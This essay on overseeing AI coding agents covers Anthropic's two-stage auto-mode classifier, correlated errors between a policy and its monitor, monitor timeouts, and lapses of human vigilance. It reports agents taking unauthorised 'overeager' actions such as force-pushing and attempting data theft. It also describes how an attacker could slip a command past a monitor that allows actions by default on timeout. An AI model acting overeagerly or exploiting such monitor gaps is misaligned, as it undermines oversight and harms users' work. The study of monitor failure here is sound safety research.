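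Moving the action into a fresh conversation removes most of this bias. Auto mode does this by giving its classifier a separate record of the session, so the classifier's remaining errors must have another cause.

### How a slow second stage let dangerous commands through

The classifier in auto mode is itself a fast check followed by a slow one. For every command that Anthropic's fixed rules don't exempt, a fast stage outputs yes or no on whether to block it. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. If the output is no, the command runs. Otherwise, a slow stage reasons step by step about the same record and makes the final decision.

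Anthropic reported how each stage did on ordinary commands, on the 52 unauthorised commands (which it calls "overeager"), and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | Ordinary commands blocked | Overeager commands missed | Data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The fast stage caught 93.4% of the overeager commands, and the slow stage lowered that share to 83%. The slow stage therefore released about 11% of the overeager commands that the fast stage had caught. By the same calculation, it released about 4% of the data thefts and 95% of the harmless commands that the fast stage had stopped.

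The slow stage was good at telling harmless commands from dangerous ones, but it still made the system miss more dangerous commands because it receives only what the fast stage has flagged. It can correct the fast stage's false alarms but not its misses, and it adds a new miss whenever it mistakes a flagged dangerous command for a harmless one.

The trade-off may still be worthwhile, depending on what the missed commands do. If an agent issued 10,000 harmless commands and 10 overeager ones, the fast stage alone would block 850 of the harmless commands and miss fewer than one of the overeager ones on average. Both stages together would block 40 harmless commands and miss between one and two overeager ones. Adding the slow stage would therefore avoid 810 needless interruptions but let through about one more overeager command.

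Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed changes to a program, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the project. The classifier identified the force-push as dangerous but treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

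These misses resemble the wrong answers about Jo. In both, detection worked but the override failed because something in the situation seemed to support the tempting answer. The misses also suggest how slow reasoning could do harm, since a stage that reasons longer has more chances to find a justification for letting the command run.

The published figures don't prove that reasoning was responsible, however. The slow stage reasons, but it also lacks the fast stage's instruction to block when in doubt. Dropping that instruction could by itself let through both harmless and dangerous commands. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to test a slow stage that reasons but still blocks when in doubt.

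The two miss rates correspond to only about 3 and 9 commands. The 11% is therefore based on five or six commands, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 23%. Anthropic also adjusted the fast stage using the same test set, so its 6.6% miss rate may be lower than it would be on new cases.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic described a two-week trial in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic studied some of the successful attacks and gave the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

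The 7% doesn't replace the 17%, because the attacks were artificial and more malicious than the agent's usual mistakes. The 89% from the study of 1,053 testers doesn't replace it either, because that study used only plainly dangerous commands. But the way Anthropic achieved the improvement fits the other evidence on second looks, because the classifier gained facts to check the command against, not just more time to think. Anthropic also made some rules absolute. For example, the classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user seems to have said, so a misreading of the user's consent can't justify an exception.

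### When the monitor shares the policy's errors

Even with a fresh conversation and more information, a monitor that learned from much the same material as the policy may make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Researchers call these correlated errors.

A little arithmetic shows why they matter. Suppose two monitors each miss a share m of harmful actions, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss the same action is

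P(both miss) = m² + ρ m(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of the actions they should catch and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), only 1% of those actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. With a correlation of 1, the monitors miss the same actions, so the second catches nothing that the first missed.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured this overlap in a system much like a fast check followed by a slow one. The fast judge, Jev, gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing any reasoning. The slow judges were three language models that reason before they answer. All four graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts, which people had already graded.

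Where Jev, a fast judge, was most confident and wrong, 96.0% of the slow judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50.3% if their errors had been independent. A slow judge could therefore have corrected at most 4% of these errors. The result was similar for a second fast judge, whose wrong answers were repeated in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with 47.9% if errors had been independent. Using a slow judge for the cases Jev was unsure about gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight. Larger and more expensive slow judges repeated the same errors.

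Some of these "errors" may only be differences in standards. On most of the graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. Even if the judges are less mistaken than they appear, they are no more useful as checks on one another. If a policy and its monitor share a standard that the developer doesn't, the monitor will approve actions that the developer would have stopped.

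Questions with definite answers show the overlap more clearly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors came on questions where models with the right answer were outvoted.

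Using a monitor from another company seems to help less than one might hope. In one of the datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was only about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some signs that models from different companies also share confident errors, though it used just 46 hard science questions. Its suggested causes include similar training material and flaws in the questions themselves.

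The 60% and 87% figures come from exam questions, so they do not estimate how often a monitor would miss a command that deletes files. They are relevant because a monitor's average miss rate can be misleading. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions that people or other models wrote for a test may catch far fewer of those that its own policy takes by mistake, because a model similar to the policy is most likely to go wrong where the policy does. A fairer test uses harmful actions that the policy itself has taken. Some recent models have become harder to oversee, so developers also need to repeat the test when they replace the policy.

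The agent and the check share fewer errors when the check relies on something other than a model's judgement. A misleading folder name may cause the same error in both the agent and a second model, but it can't affect a program that looks up whether a backup of the folder exists.

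## What does time pressure do to an override?

A check that would have caught an error can fail if it has to finish sooner. Psychologists often use evidence-accumulation models to explain why hurrying causes mistakes. In these models, a person adds up noisy evidence over time and responds when the total reaches a threshold. Someone facing a deadline can lower the threshold to respond sooner, but the response is then based on less evidence.

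Suppose each piece of evidence favours the right response 60% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. The total starts at zero, rises by one for each piece that favours the right response and falls by one for each piece that favours the wrong one. The person gives the right response if the total reaches k, and the wrong one if it reaches −k. The chance of an error is

P(error) = 1 / [1 + (0.6 / 0.4)^k]

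Lowering the person's threshold from 10 to 3 reduces the average number of pieces of evidence needed from 48 to about 8, but raises the error rate from 1.7% to 23%. The evidence is equally good at either threshold, but a short run of misleading evidence can be enough to reach the lower one and cause an error.

### Why hurrying favours the habit

A habit can give one response a head start. Suppose the total starts two steps closer to the habitual response and everything else stays the same.

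| Threshold | Errors with no habit | Errors when the habit is wrong | Errors when the habit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 12% | 28% | 4% |
| 3 | 23% | 63% | 5% |

At a threshold of 10, the head start makes little difference because the total still has many steps to go. At a threshold of 3, a wrong habit needs only one more step while the right response needs five, so the person does worse than a coin toss. When the habit is right, hurrying does very little harm, so a deadline would seem almost harmless on a test made up mostly of such cases.

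*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence that habits get a head start. The 60 participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key for each target on a screen, and in some blocks the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions. Occasionally two targets appeared, and people had to choose the one more likely to earn a point. A model of their choices and response times showed a starting bias towards the better target when the sequence led to it, but people held the habit back when the sequence led to the worse one. The head start is therefore not fixed, at least for people who have had two days to learn where the habit misleads them.

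One remedy is to raise the threshold, which delays the response. This happens in Wiecki and Frank's brain model when two responses compete. A deadline limits how long the delay can last.

### Fast errors and slow errors

Sorting responses in the flanker task by speed shows the effect of hurrying. *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* describes the typical pattern. When the surrounding symbols agree with the middle one, people are accurate at any speed. When the symbols conflict, the fastest responses are wrong more than half the time, and accuracy rises steadily as response times increase from 300 to 500 ms. Guessing would be right half the time, so something must be pulling the fastest responses towards the wrong answer. In the paper's model, early choices mostly follow what the person expected beforehand, and later ones follow the evidence. Fifty simulated participants showed a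 similar dip below chance.

In the accumulation example, errors are faster than right answers on average only when the habit is wrong, because the total then starts closer to the wrong answer. Without a habit, both take equally long on average. When the habit is right, the rare errors are slower, because the total first has to undo its head start toward the right answer.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2026), in *Errors, fast and slow*, tested a more general model, in which several processes influence the response. The model predicts whether errors will be faster or slower than correct answers depending on whether those processes agree or conflict, which researchers can determine before collecting data. The predictions held up well across 20 datasets from 31 experiments. Speed alone is therefore a poor warning sign. A monitor that checked only an agent's quickest decisions would catch errors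 of habit but could miss those the agent makes when its habits are sound.

### Habits that appear only under pressure

Psychologists have found it hard to produce habits in the laboratory. Even after practising a response for days, people adapt with little trouble when the experimenter changes the rule. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, suspected that habits had formed but that people had time to replace the habitual response before moving.

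Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar symbols, with 4,000 practice trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed about 44 trials to master the new arrangement, compared with 40 for symbols they had barely practised, so by this measure the four days of practice had not created a habit.

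Next, people had to respond exactly on the last of four evenly spaced tones, and the symbol appeared 0 to 1,200 ms before that tone. With less than about 300 ms to prepare, they could only guess. With 300 to 600 ms, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly stopped doing so. The same people did not show this pattern with symbols they had barely practised.

The researchers explain this with two preparation times. The old response is ready at time T_A and the new one at a later time T_B, when it replaces the old one. A person who moves at time t makes a habitual error if

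T_A < t < T_B

In a second experiment, 14 people practised for 20 days and made even more habitual errors when they had to respond early. The old response had become ready sooner, which left more time for people to give it before the new one was ready. The new response took no longer to prepare than after four days of practice, so the extra errors don't show that the habit had become harder to override.

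The experiment suggests a weakness in how developers usually test AI systems. A system that follows a new rule perfectly in an unhurried test may still contain the old behaviour, which will return when the correction comes too late.

People can shorten the dangerous interval somewhat. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) found, in two experiments that also forced people to respond at set times, that people prepared the goal-directed response sooner when they could earn a reward.

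Time pressure seems to do more harm when people must replace a response than when they must only withhold it. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026, *Does time pressure reveal habits?*) trained two groups for six days to respond to coloured buildings by choosing a phone or a bicycle. One group, of 28 people, then had to swap the two responses for some buildings. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on 64% of the swapped buildings and 89% of the others, and the gap shrank as they got more time. The other group, of 29, had to stop responding to buildings that no longer led to anything worthwhile. They held back on about 83% of those trials even when they had the least time to prepare, and extra time didn't help.

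Not all of this restraint was control. In the shortest interval, people also failed to respond to about a fifth of the buildings that still paid, apparently because they had no response ready. Once the researchers allowed for this, habitual responding did fall a little with more time. Many people had also forgotten which building led to which outcome, and more time would not fix that. Still, doing nothing is the only response that requires no preparation, so an override that only has to stop an action should work better under a deadline than one that has to find a better action.

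### Reasoning against a deadline

In an influential 2005 experiment, Jonathan Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes asked people whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed from the premises, either at their own pace or within 10 seconds. Under the deadline, people relied more on whether a conclusion was believable and less on whether it was valid. In 2010, Takeo Tsujii and Sayako Watanabe reported a similar result with 48 people. Cutting the time from 20 seconds to 10 reduced accuracy only when belief and logic pointed to different answers, as one would expect if the deadline favours a ready-made response.

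But people still give many correct answers under a deadline. In Bago and De Neys's two-response experiments, a three-second limit did not make correct first answers less common.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a deadline can only prevent corrections that extra time would have allowed. On Bago and De Neys's reasoning problems, a second look rarely corrected an error, so a deadline could prevent few corrections. In the Stroop version, a second look corrected most errors, so a deadline would have prevented far more. Before a developer adds checking time, it is worth measuring how often the check corrects an error when it has plenty of time.

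### Models in a world that does not wait

Most tests of language models put them under no time pressure, because nothing happens until the model answers. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds time pressure by using three simple games that advance each time the model has written a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen an action.

When the allowance fell from 32,000 tokens per move to 4,000, the score of a model that reasoned at length dropped from 0.92 to 0.05, out of a maximum of 1. Time pressure did not affect a model that answered without long reasoning, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. A system that combined the two, letting a fast model read the slow one's unfinished reasoning, dropped only from 0.90 to 0.58 under time pressure.

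The same reversal appears with much newer models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, the fast decision model from the grading study, which took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when the game paused for each response. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

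The fastest model in the comparison did not score best. It took a quarter of a second and scored 7.42, while the top scorer took 0.82 seconds and scored 16.62. The slow model was more useful between games, when it studied Jev's failures and wrote it instructions. The instructions raised Jev's average to 24.19 without any slow reasoning during play.

Whether a fast, weak model wins depends on how much harm a bad decision does compared with a late one. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of several sizes from one family in a fighting game and in simulated trading with real share prices from a single day. It also sped up some models by storing their numbers less precisely, which makes the answers worse.

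| Task | Model size (billions of parameters) | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting game | 7 | 354 ms | rating 2.33 |
| Fighting game | 3 | 195 ms | rating 5.99 |
| Fighting game | 1.5 | 142 ms | rating −1.25 |
| Trading | 14 | 801 ms | 23% gain |
| Trading | 14, compressed | 713 ms | 27% gain |
| Trading | 7 | 619 ms | 3% loss |
| Trading | 7, compressed | 394 ms | 13% loss |

In the fighting game, the 3-billion-parameter model beat the larger, slower one. The smallest model gained nothing from its extra speed, because the game accepts only about five actions a second. In trading, the smaller model lost money, and speeding it up made the losses worse. A fast monitor with poor judgement could also make outcomes worse.

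Robot control shows similar variation between tasks. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) compared a planner, which simulates many possible movements before each step, with a small network trained to imitate it. On one set of movement tasks, the planner took 27 ms per step and scored 820, while the network took 1.6 ms and scored 623. Using the planner only in unfamiliar situations gave a score of 823 at 12 ms per step. On another set, the planner had no measurable benefit. It succeeded 84% of the time and the network alone 87%, a difference well within the margin of error.

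Much of the damage from time pressure also depends on training. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small model on the games Frogger and Snake. A copy trained on games that waited for its move lost at least 97% of its reward at the highest time pressure. Another copy, trained with gradually increasing time pressure, lost 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones, and did at least as well as a copy trained to act without reasoning. A slow model may therefore fail under a deadline only because it wasn't trained to meet one.

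### When the clock cuts off a check

A time limit can stop a monitor before it reaches a verdict. In the games that Wen and colleagues used, a reasoning model cut off at its limit usually produced no action, so the game applied a default. The snake kept moving in the same direction, and the cook in a kitchen game stood still. Under these limits, the reasoning model scored 0.01, while the model without long reasoning scored 0.39.

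A monitor also needs a default decision for when it runs out of time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. When the monitor finishes, it blocks 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It runs out of time on 2% of the harmless actions and 30% of the harmful ones, because harmful actions tend to be more complicated.

| Default at timeout | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
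|---|---|---|
| Allow | 37 | 97 |
| Block | 7 | 295 |

The monitor times out on only 2.3% of all actions, but when the default is "allow", those timeouts cause 30 of the 37 misses. An attacker can also easily exploit this default by making the harmful command too long to check. When the default is "block", the same trick only stops the attacker's own command, but someone who can slow the monitor down could stop useful work.

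Blocking is also safe only where stopping is safe. An agent about to delete a folder can wait, but a snake heading for a wall or a car in traffic can't. In those cases, the default has to be a fallback action, such as braking.

The system can instead require the monitor to answer when time runs out. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models partway through mathematics and programming problems and found that later interruptions generally produced better answers, so unfinished reasoning has some value. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times longer than usual. A monitor that did this would still miss its deadline, so the system would still need a default.

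### When a check must answer early

A monitor that cuts its check short to meet a deadline still returns a verdict, which looks the same as one from a full check. Because no timeout occurs, the default for timeouts never applies.

Wu and colleagues also told models to answer faster without forcing them to stop. This did little harm on easy problems, but accuracy fell by up to 30% on harder ones, largely because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately. The researchers could properly interrupt only open models of modest size, so the figure may not hold for the strongest current systems.

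Such a monitor's starting bias is the closest thing it has to a default. Because most actions are harmless, a monitor that has learned from ordinary use may start out close to "allow". If it worked like the accumulation example, with a threshold of 3 and a two-step head start towards "allow", it would approve 63% of the harmful actions and block 5% of the harmless ones. The same head start towards "block" would swap these two error rates.

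Neither bias makes the early verdict better informed. A bias towards blocking makes sense if a slower check can review the blocks, as in auto mode, where the fast stage blocks uncertain cases. With a bias towards allowing, a later review can't stop a wrongly allowed action, because it has already run.

### When the verdict is out of date

A monitor can also reach a verdict that was right when it started reasoning but is wrong by the time it takes effect. Pan and colleagues describe a game of Snake in which turning left was safe when the model looked at the board. The model took 824 ms to answer, but the snake moved every 667 ms, so it was one row further down when the turn took effect, and it hit an obstacle. They therefore measure the age of an action from the observation until the action takes effect, including any wait after the model has answered.

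A blocking monitor does not solve this problem, because the world can still change while the agent waits. For example, a monitor might confirm that a folder contains only temporary files, and another program might then save a report there before the deletion runs. An ordinary timeout rule will not help because the verdict did arrive, so the system needs a way to detect that the verdict has expired.

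If the default for an expired approval is "allow", the deletion goes ahead and the report is lost. If the default is "block", the monitor has to check again. Blocking works when the folder changes once a day, but if the folder changes every second and a check takes ten seconds, every approval will expire before it arrives and the agent will never act.

Sending the monitor new information while it reasons may not be better than starting again. When Wu and colleagues changed a problem while models were partway through solving it, accuracy fell by up to 60%, with the greatest losses when the change came late. Some models treated the correction as doubtful and carried on with the original problem. When an added sentence stated that the user had confirmed the change, models stopped doing this on easier mathematics problems but not on the hardest ones.

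Training can also help. Schneider and colleagues trained the model with each new game state added to its context while it was still reasoning. This raised the score on familiar Snake tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 when the model had 200 tokens between moves, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when it had 50, probably because it had too little time to use the latest information.

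## What do limited capacity and rare alarms do to a monitor?

A monitor with plenty of time to respond can still fail because it is busy with something else, has been watching for hours, or is watching for something that almost never happens. Someone who approves an agent's commands late in the afternoon may face all three problems at once, so it is hard to tell from everyday experience which one causes the errors. Psychologists have studied them in separate experiments.

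### Doing two things at once

When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, people answer the second one late. Psychologists have known about this delay, called the psychological refractory period, since at least 1931. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things at once but can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose that perceiving a signal takes 100 ms, choosing a response 200 ms and moving 100 ms, so a single response takes 400 ms. If a second signal comes 50 ms after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 ms but can't start choosing a response to it until 300 ms, when the first choice is finished. The second response therefore takes 550 ms. If the gap is 200 ms or more, the person doesn't have to wait. A rival theory is that both choices happen at the same time and share a limited capacity, and that the second is slow because people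 give most of that capacity to the first.

Stopping seemed to be an exception because, with a single stop signal, making the main task harder doesn't slow people's stopping. But most of the experiments that showed this had kept the decision to stop very easy. *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* made that decision harder in four experiments with 192 people.

Participants judged a digit or letter, and on a quarter of trials a shape or pattern appeared beside it. If it was the stop shape, they had to cancel their response and press a key for the shape's position. They had to ignore all the others. The stop shape never changed for half the participants, and for the rest it changed every trial or every four trials.

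| | Same stop shape throughout | Stop shape keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed stops, compared with ordinary responses | 43 ms faster | 7 ms slower |
| Delay caused by a shape to ignore | 93 ms | 130 ms |
| Extra errors caused by a shape to ignore | 4 points | 7 points |

The results fitted an independent race between going and stopping only in the group whose stop shape stayed the same. Even that group slowed down when they saw shapes they should have ignored. Deciding whether to stop therefore seems to use the same capacity as the main task, and to use it for longer when the decision is hard.

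People might instead have stopped at every shape and then restarted if it was the wrong one. That strategy would have been most useful to the group whose stop shape kept changing, but the response times suggested that mainly the other group used it. Verbruggen and Logan think varying degrees of shared capacity are a simpler explanation for both groups' results.

A developer who approves an agent's commands while writing other code is closer to the harder condition, because each command requires a new judgment. An AI monitor shares capacity with the policy only if an engineer runs both on the same hardware, so the human limit doesn't necessarily apply to it.

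### Watching for a long time

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed targets on long watches. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. Occasionally the pointer took a double step, and the observer had to press a key. Observers missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Most of the decline came early in the watch.

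Mackworth could prevent the decline in several ways. Observers kept up their performance if they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or if they took amphetamine, which suggests a biological cause. But telling them after each signal whether they had caught it also worked. Feedback gives observers no rest, so some of the decline must have depended on motivation or on what they had come to expect.

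Later researchers distinguished three changes that can occur during a long watch. People can demand stronger evidence before they report a signal, become worse at telling signals from everything else, or have their attention lapse altogether. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman found that people became worse at distinguishing signals mainly when events came quickly and they had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence that all three changes contribute.

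A double step on Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The same is true of a permission prompt. Fading attention could still matter in these cases, but only by making people move on too soon.

### Looking for something rare

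Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7% when half of the displays contained a target to 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff. The effect matters in their work because real targets are even rarer there. A North American radiologist who screens 1,000 women for breast cancer can expect to see three or four cancers.

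*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading explanation, which has two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. They can still tell targets from other objects about as well as when targets are common, but they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

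A monitor with no human weaknesses would do the same if its aim was to make as few errors as possible. Suppose it gives each action a suspicion score. Scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, scores for harmful ones have a mean of d, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

x = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[ (1 − p) C_F / (p C_M) ]

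where p is the share of actions that are harmful, C_F is the cost of a false alarm and C_M is the cost of a miss. With d = 3 and equal costs, the results are as follows.

| Share harmful | Best threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

When 1% of actions are harmful, the higher threshold reduces total errors from 6.7% of all actions to 0.6%, but the monitor then misses half of the harmful actions. If a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold returns to 1.50. A classifier trained on ordinary traffic, with every error counted equally, will tend to end up with the high threshold, so its developers have to give misses more weight.

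Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which the effect in people was larger, or appeared only, when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. They mostly learned that another "nothing there" was correct. Without feedback, the shift can reverse in some sorting tasks, and people begin to count milder cases as members of the rare category. When a user approves a command, usually nothing bad happens, which is also a form of feedback.

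Mind wandering may also cause misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) examined how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. This explanation is hard to separate from a higher threshold for reporting a target, since a person who isn't really looking will also answer that nothing is there.

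The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection of rare targets inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials to breast screening was no more sensitive than having each case screened twice.

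As AI agents improve, their harmful actions become rarer, and human reviewers become more likely to miss the ones that remain. Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because the people watching them become complacent.

### When checking does not seem worth the effort

Some failures to check may be choices. In 2013, Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed that people set their level of control by its expected value:

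EVC(c) = Σ P(outcome | c) × value(outcome) − cost(c)

Here c is a kind and amount of control, such as reading a command closely. The sum weights the value of each outcome by its probability given c, and the last term is the effort. In this theory, people choose the c with the highest EVC.

Suppose that reading a permission prompt carefully takes 18 seconds longer than glancing at it and raises the chance of catching a harmful command from 5% to 90%. A harmful command that gets through takes five hours to repair. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, careful reading saves an average of 153 seconds of repairs per prompt, far more than the extra 18 seconds it takes. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, it saves only about 15 seconds, so glancing is the better choice. The user can't easily tell which rate applies, because fifty harmless prompts in a row would happen 61% of the time at the higher rate and 95%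 at the lower one.

If effort follows value, rewards should reduce the rarity effect, and they do to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger influence.

Machines can make the same calculation. IDPR, the controller that decides when to run a slow reasoning model, subtracts a penalty for the predicted computation from the predicted gain. If its designers set the penalty too high, it will leave errors unchecked for the same reason a busy user does.

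### Does self-control run out?

Another theory held that self-control uses up a limited resource. In a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, people who had to resist chocolate and eat radishes gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for those who could eat the chocolate. Baumeister called this "ego depletion". A 2010 analysis of 198 tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

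The effect later failed to replicate. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same procedure with more than 2,000 people and found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. In 2021, a second project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people found an effect of 0.06. Many of the earlier results were probably published because they happened to be positive.

These failures leave open whether much longer work impairs control. In *Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors*, Taddeini, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025) had 25 adults do two 45-minute blocks of demanding tasks on one day and easy versions of the same tasks on another. In the demanding versions, participants kept a straight face during funny videos, gave false answers to simple questions on cue, and named colours in the Stroop task. They did a go/no-go task before the first block and after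 each block.

People failed to hold back on 39% of the trials where they should have before the demanding tasks, and on 48% afterward. The rate barely changed after the easy tasks, going from 44% to 43%. Responses faster than 200 ms also rose from 14% to 20% after the demanding tasks, and people whose fast responses increased more tended to have a larger increase in errors.

The study is small, and people happened to make fewer errors at the start of the demanding day than at the start of the easy one, so part of the increase may be a return to their usual level. The difference between the days was also no longer statistically clear once the researchers removed the fast responses. But the demanding work lasted 90 minutes, compared with only a few minutes in the failed replications, so the results don't contradict each other.

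They don't require a resource that runs out, either. People reported about equal effort and sleepiness after both kinds of task. Taddeini and colleagues suggest that fast, automatic responses take less effort and still work well in a task where 90% of the stimuli call for a press. In expected-value terms, tired people may switch to a strategy that takes less effort and is usually right.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

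In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. A research company recruited the testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. The dangerous commands appeared only in the text of the permission prompt, so none of them ran.

Anthropic also reported how often one side blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to fill in this table.

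| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A system that ran a command only if both the classifier and the tester approved it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so their errors were somewhat correlated. The commands that the classifier allowed apparently looked harmless to people too.

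The testers' decline, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, could reflect tiredness or the rarity effect. A follow-up could separate the two by giving some testers a rest and telling others that they had just approved something dangerous. Rest should mainly help the tired testers. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, unless the researchers randomized the position of the dangerous command.

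The comparison is also limited because Anthropic reported only how many dangerous commands each side caught. A monitor that blocked everything would score 100% on that measure. The classifier's low false alarm rate comes from a different test. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by November 2026.

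None of this eliminates the gap of 75 percentage points, but the gap is between the classifier and people who were clicking through prompts in somebody else's project. In an earlier post, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What people approve in their own work

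Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do read some of what it presents. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

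Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had approved everything in advance and was no longer acting as a monitor, so greater vigilance would not have helped. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files.

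Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work.

People can come to approve more readily over months as well as minutes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Detailed comments fell by 22% from people's earliest tenth of reviews to their latest tenth.

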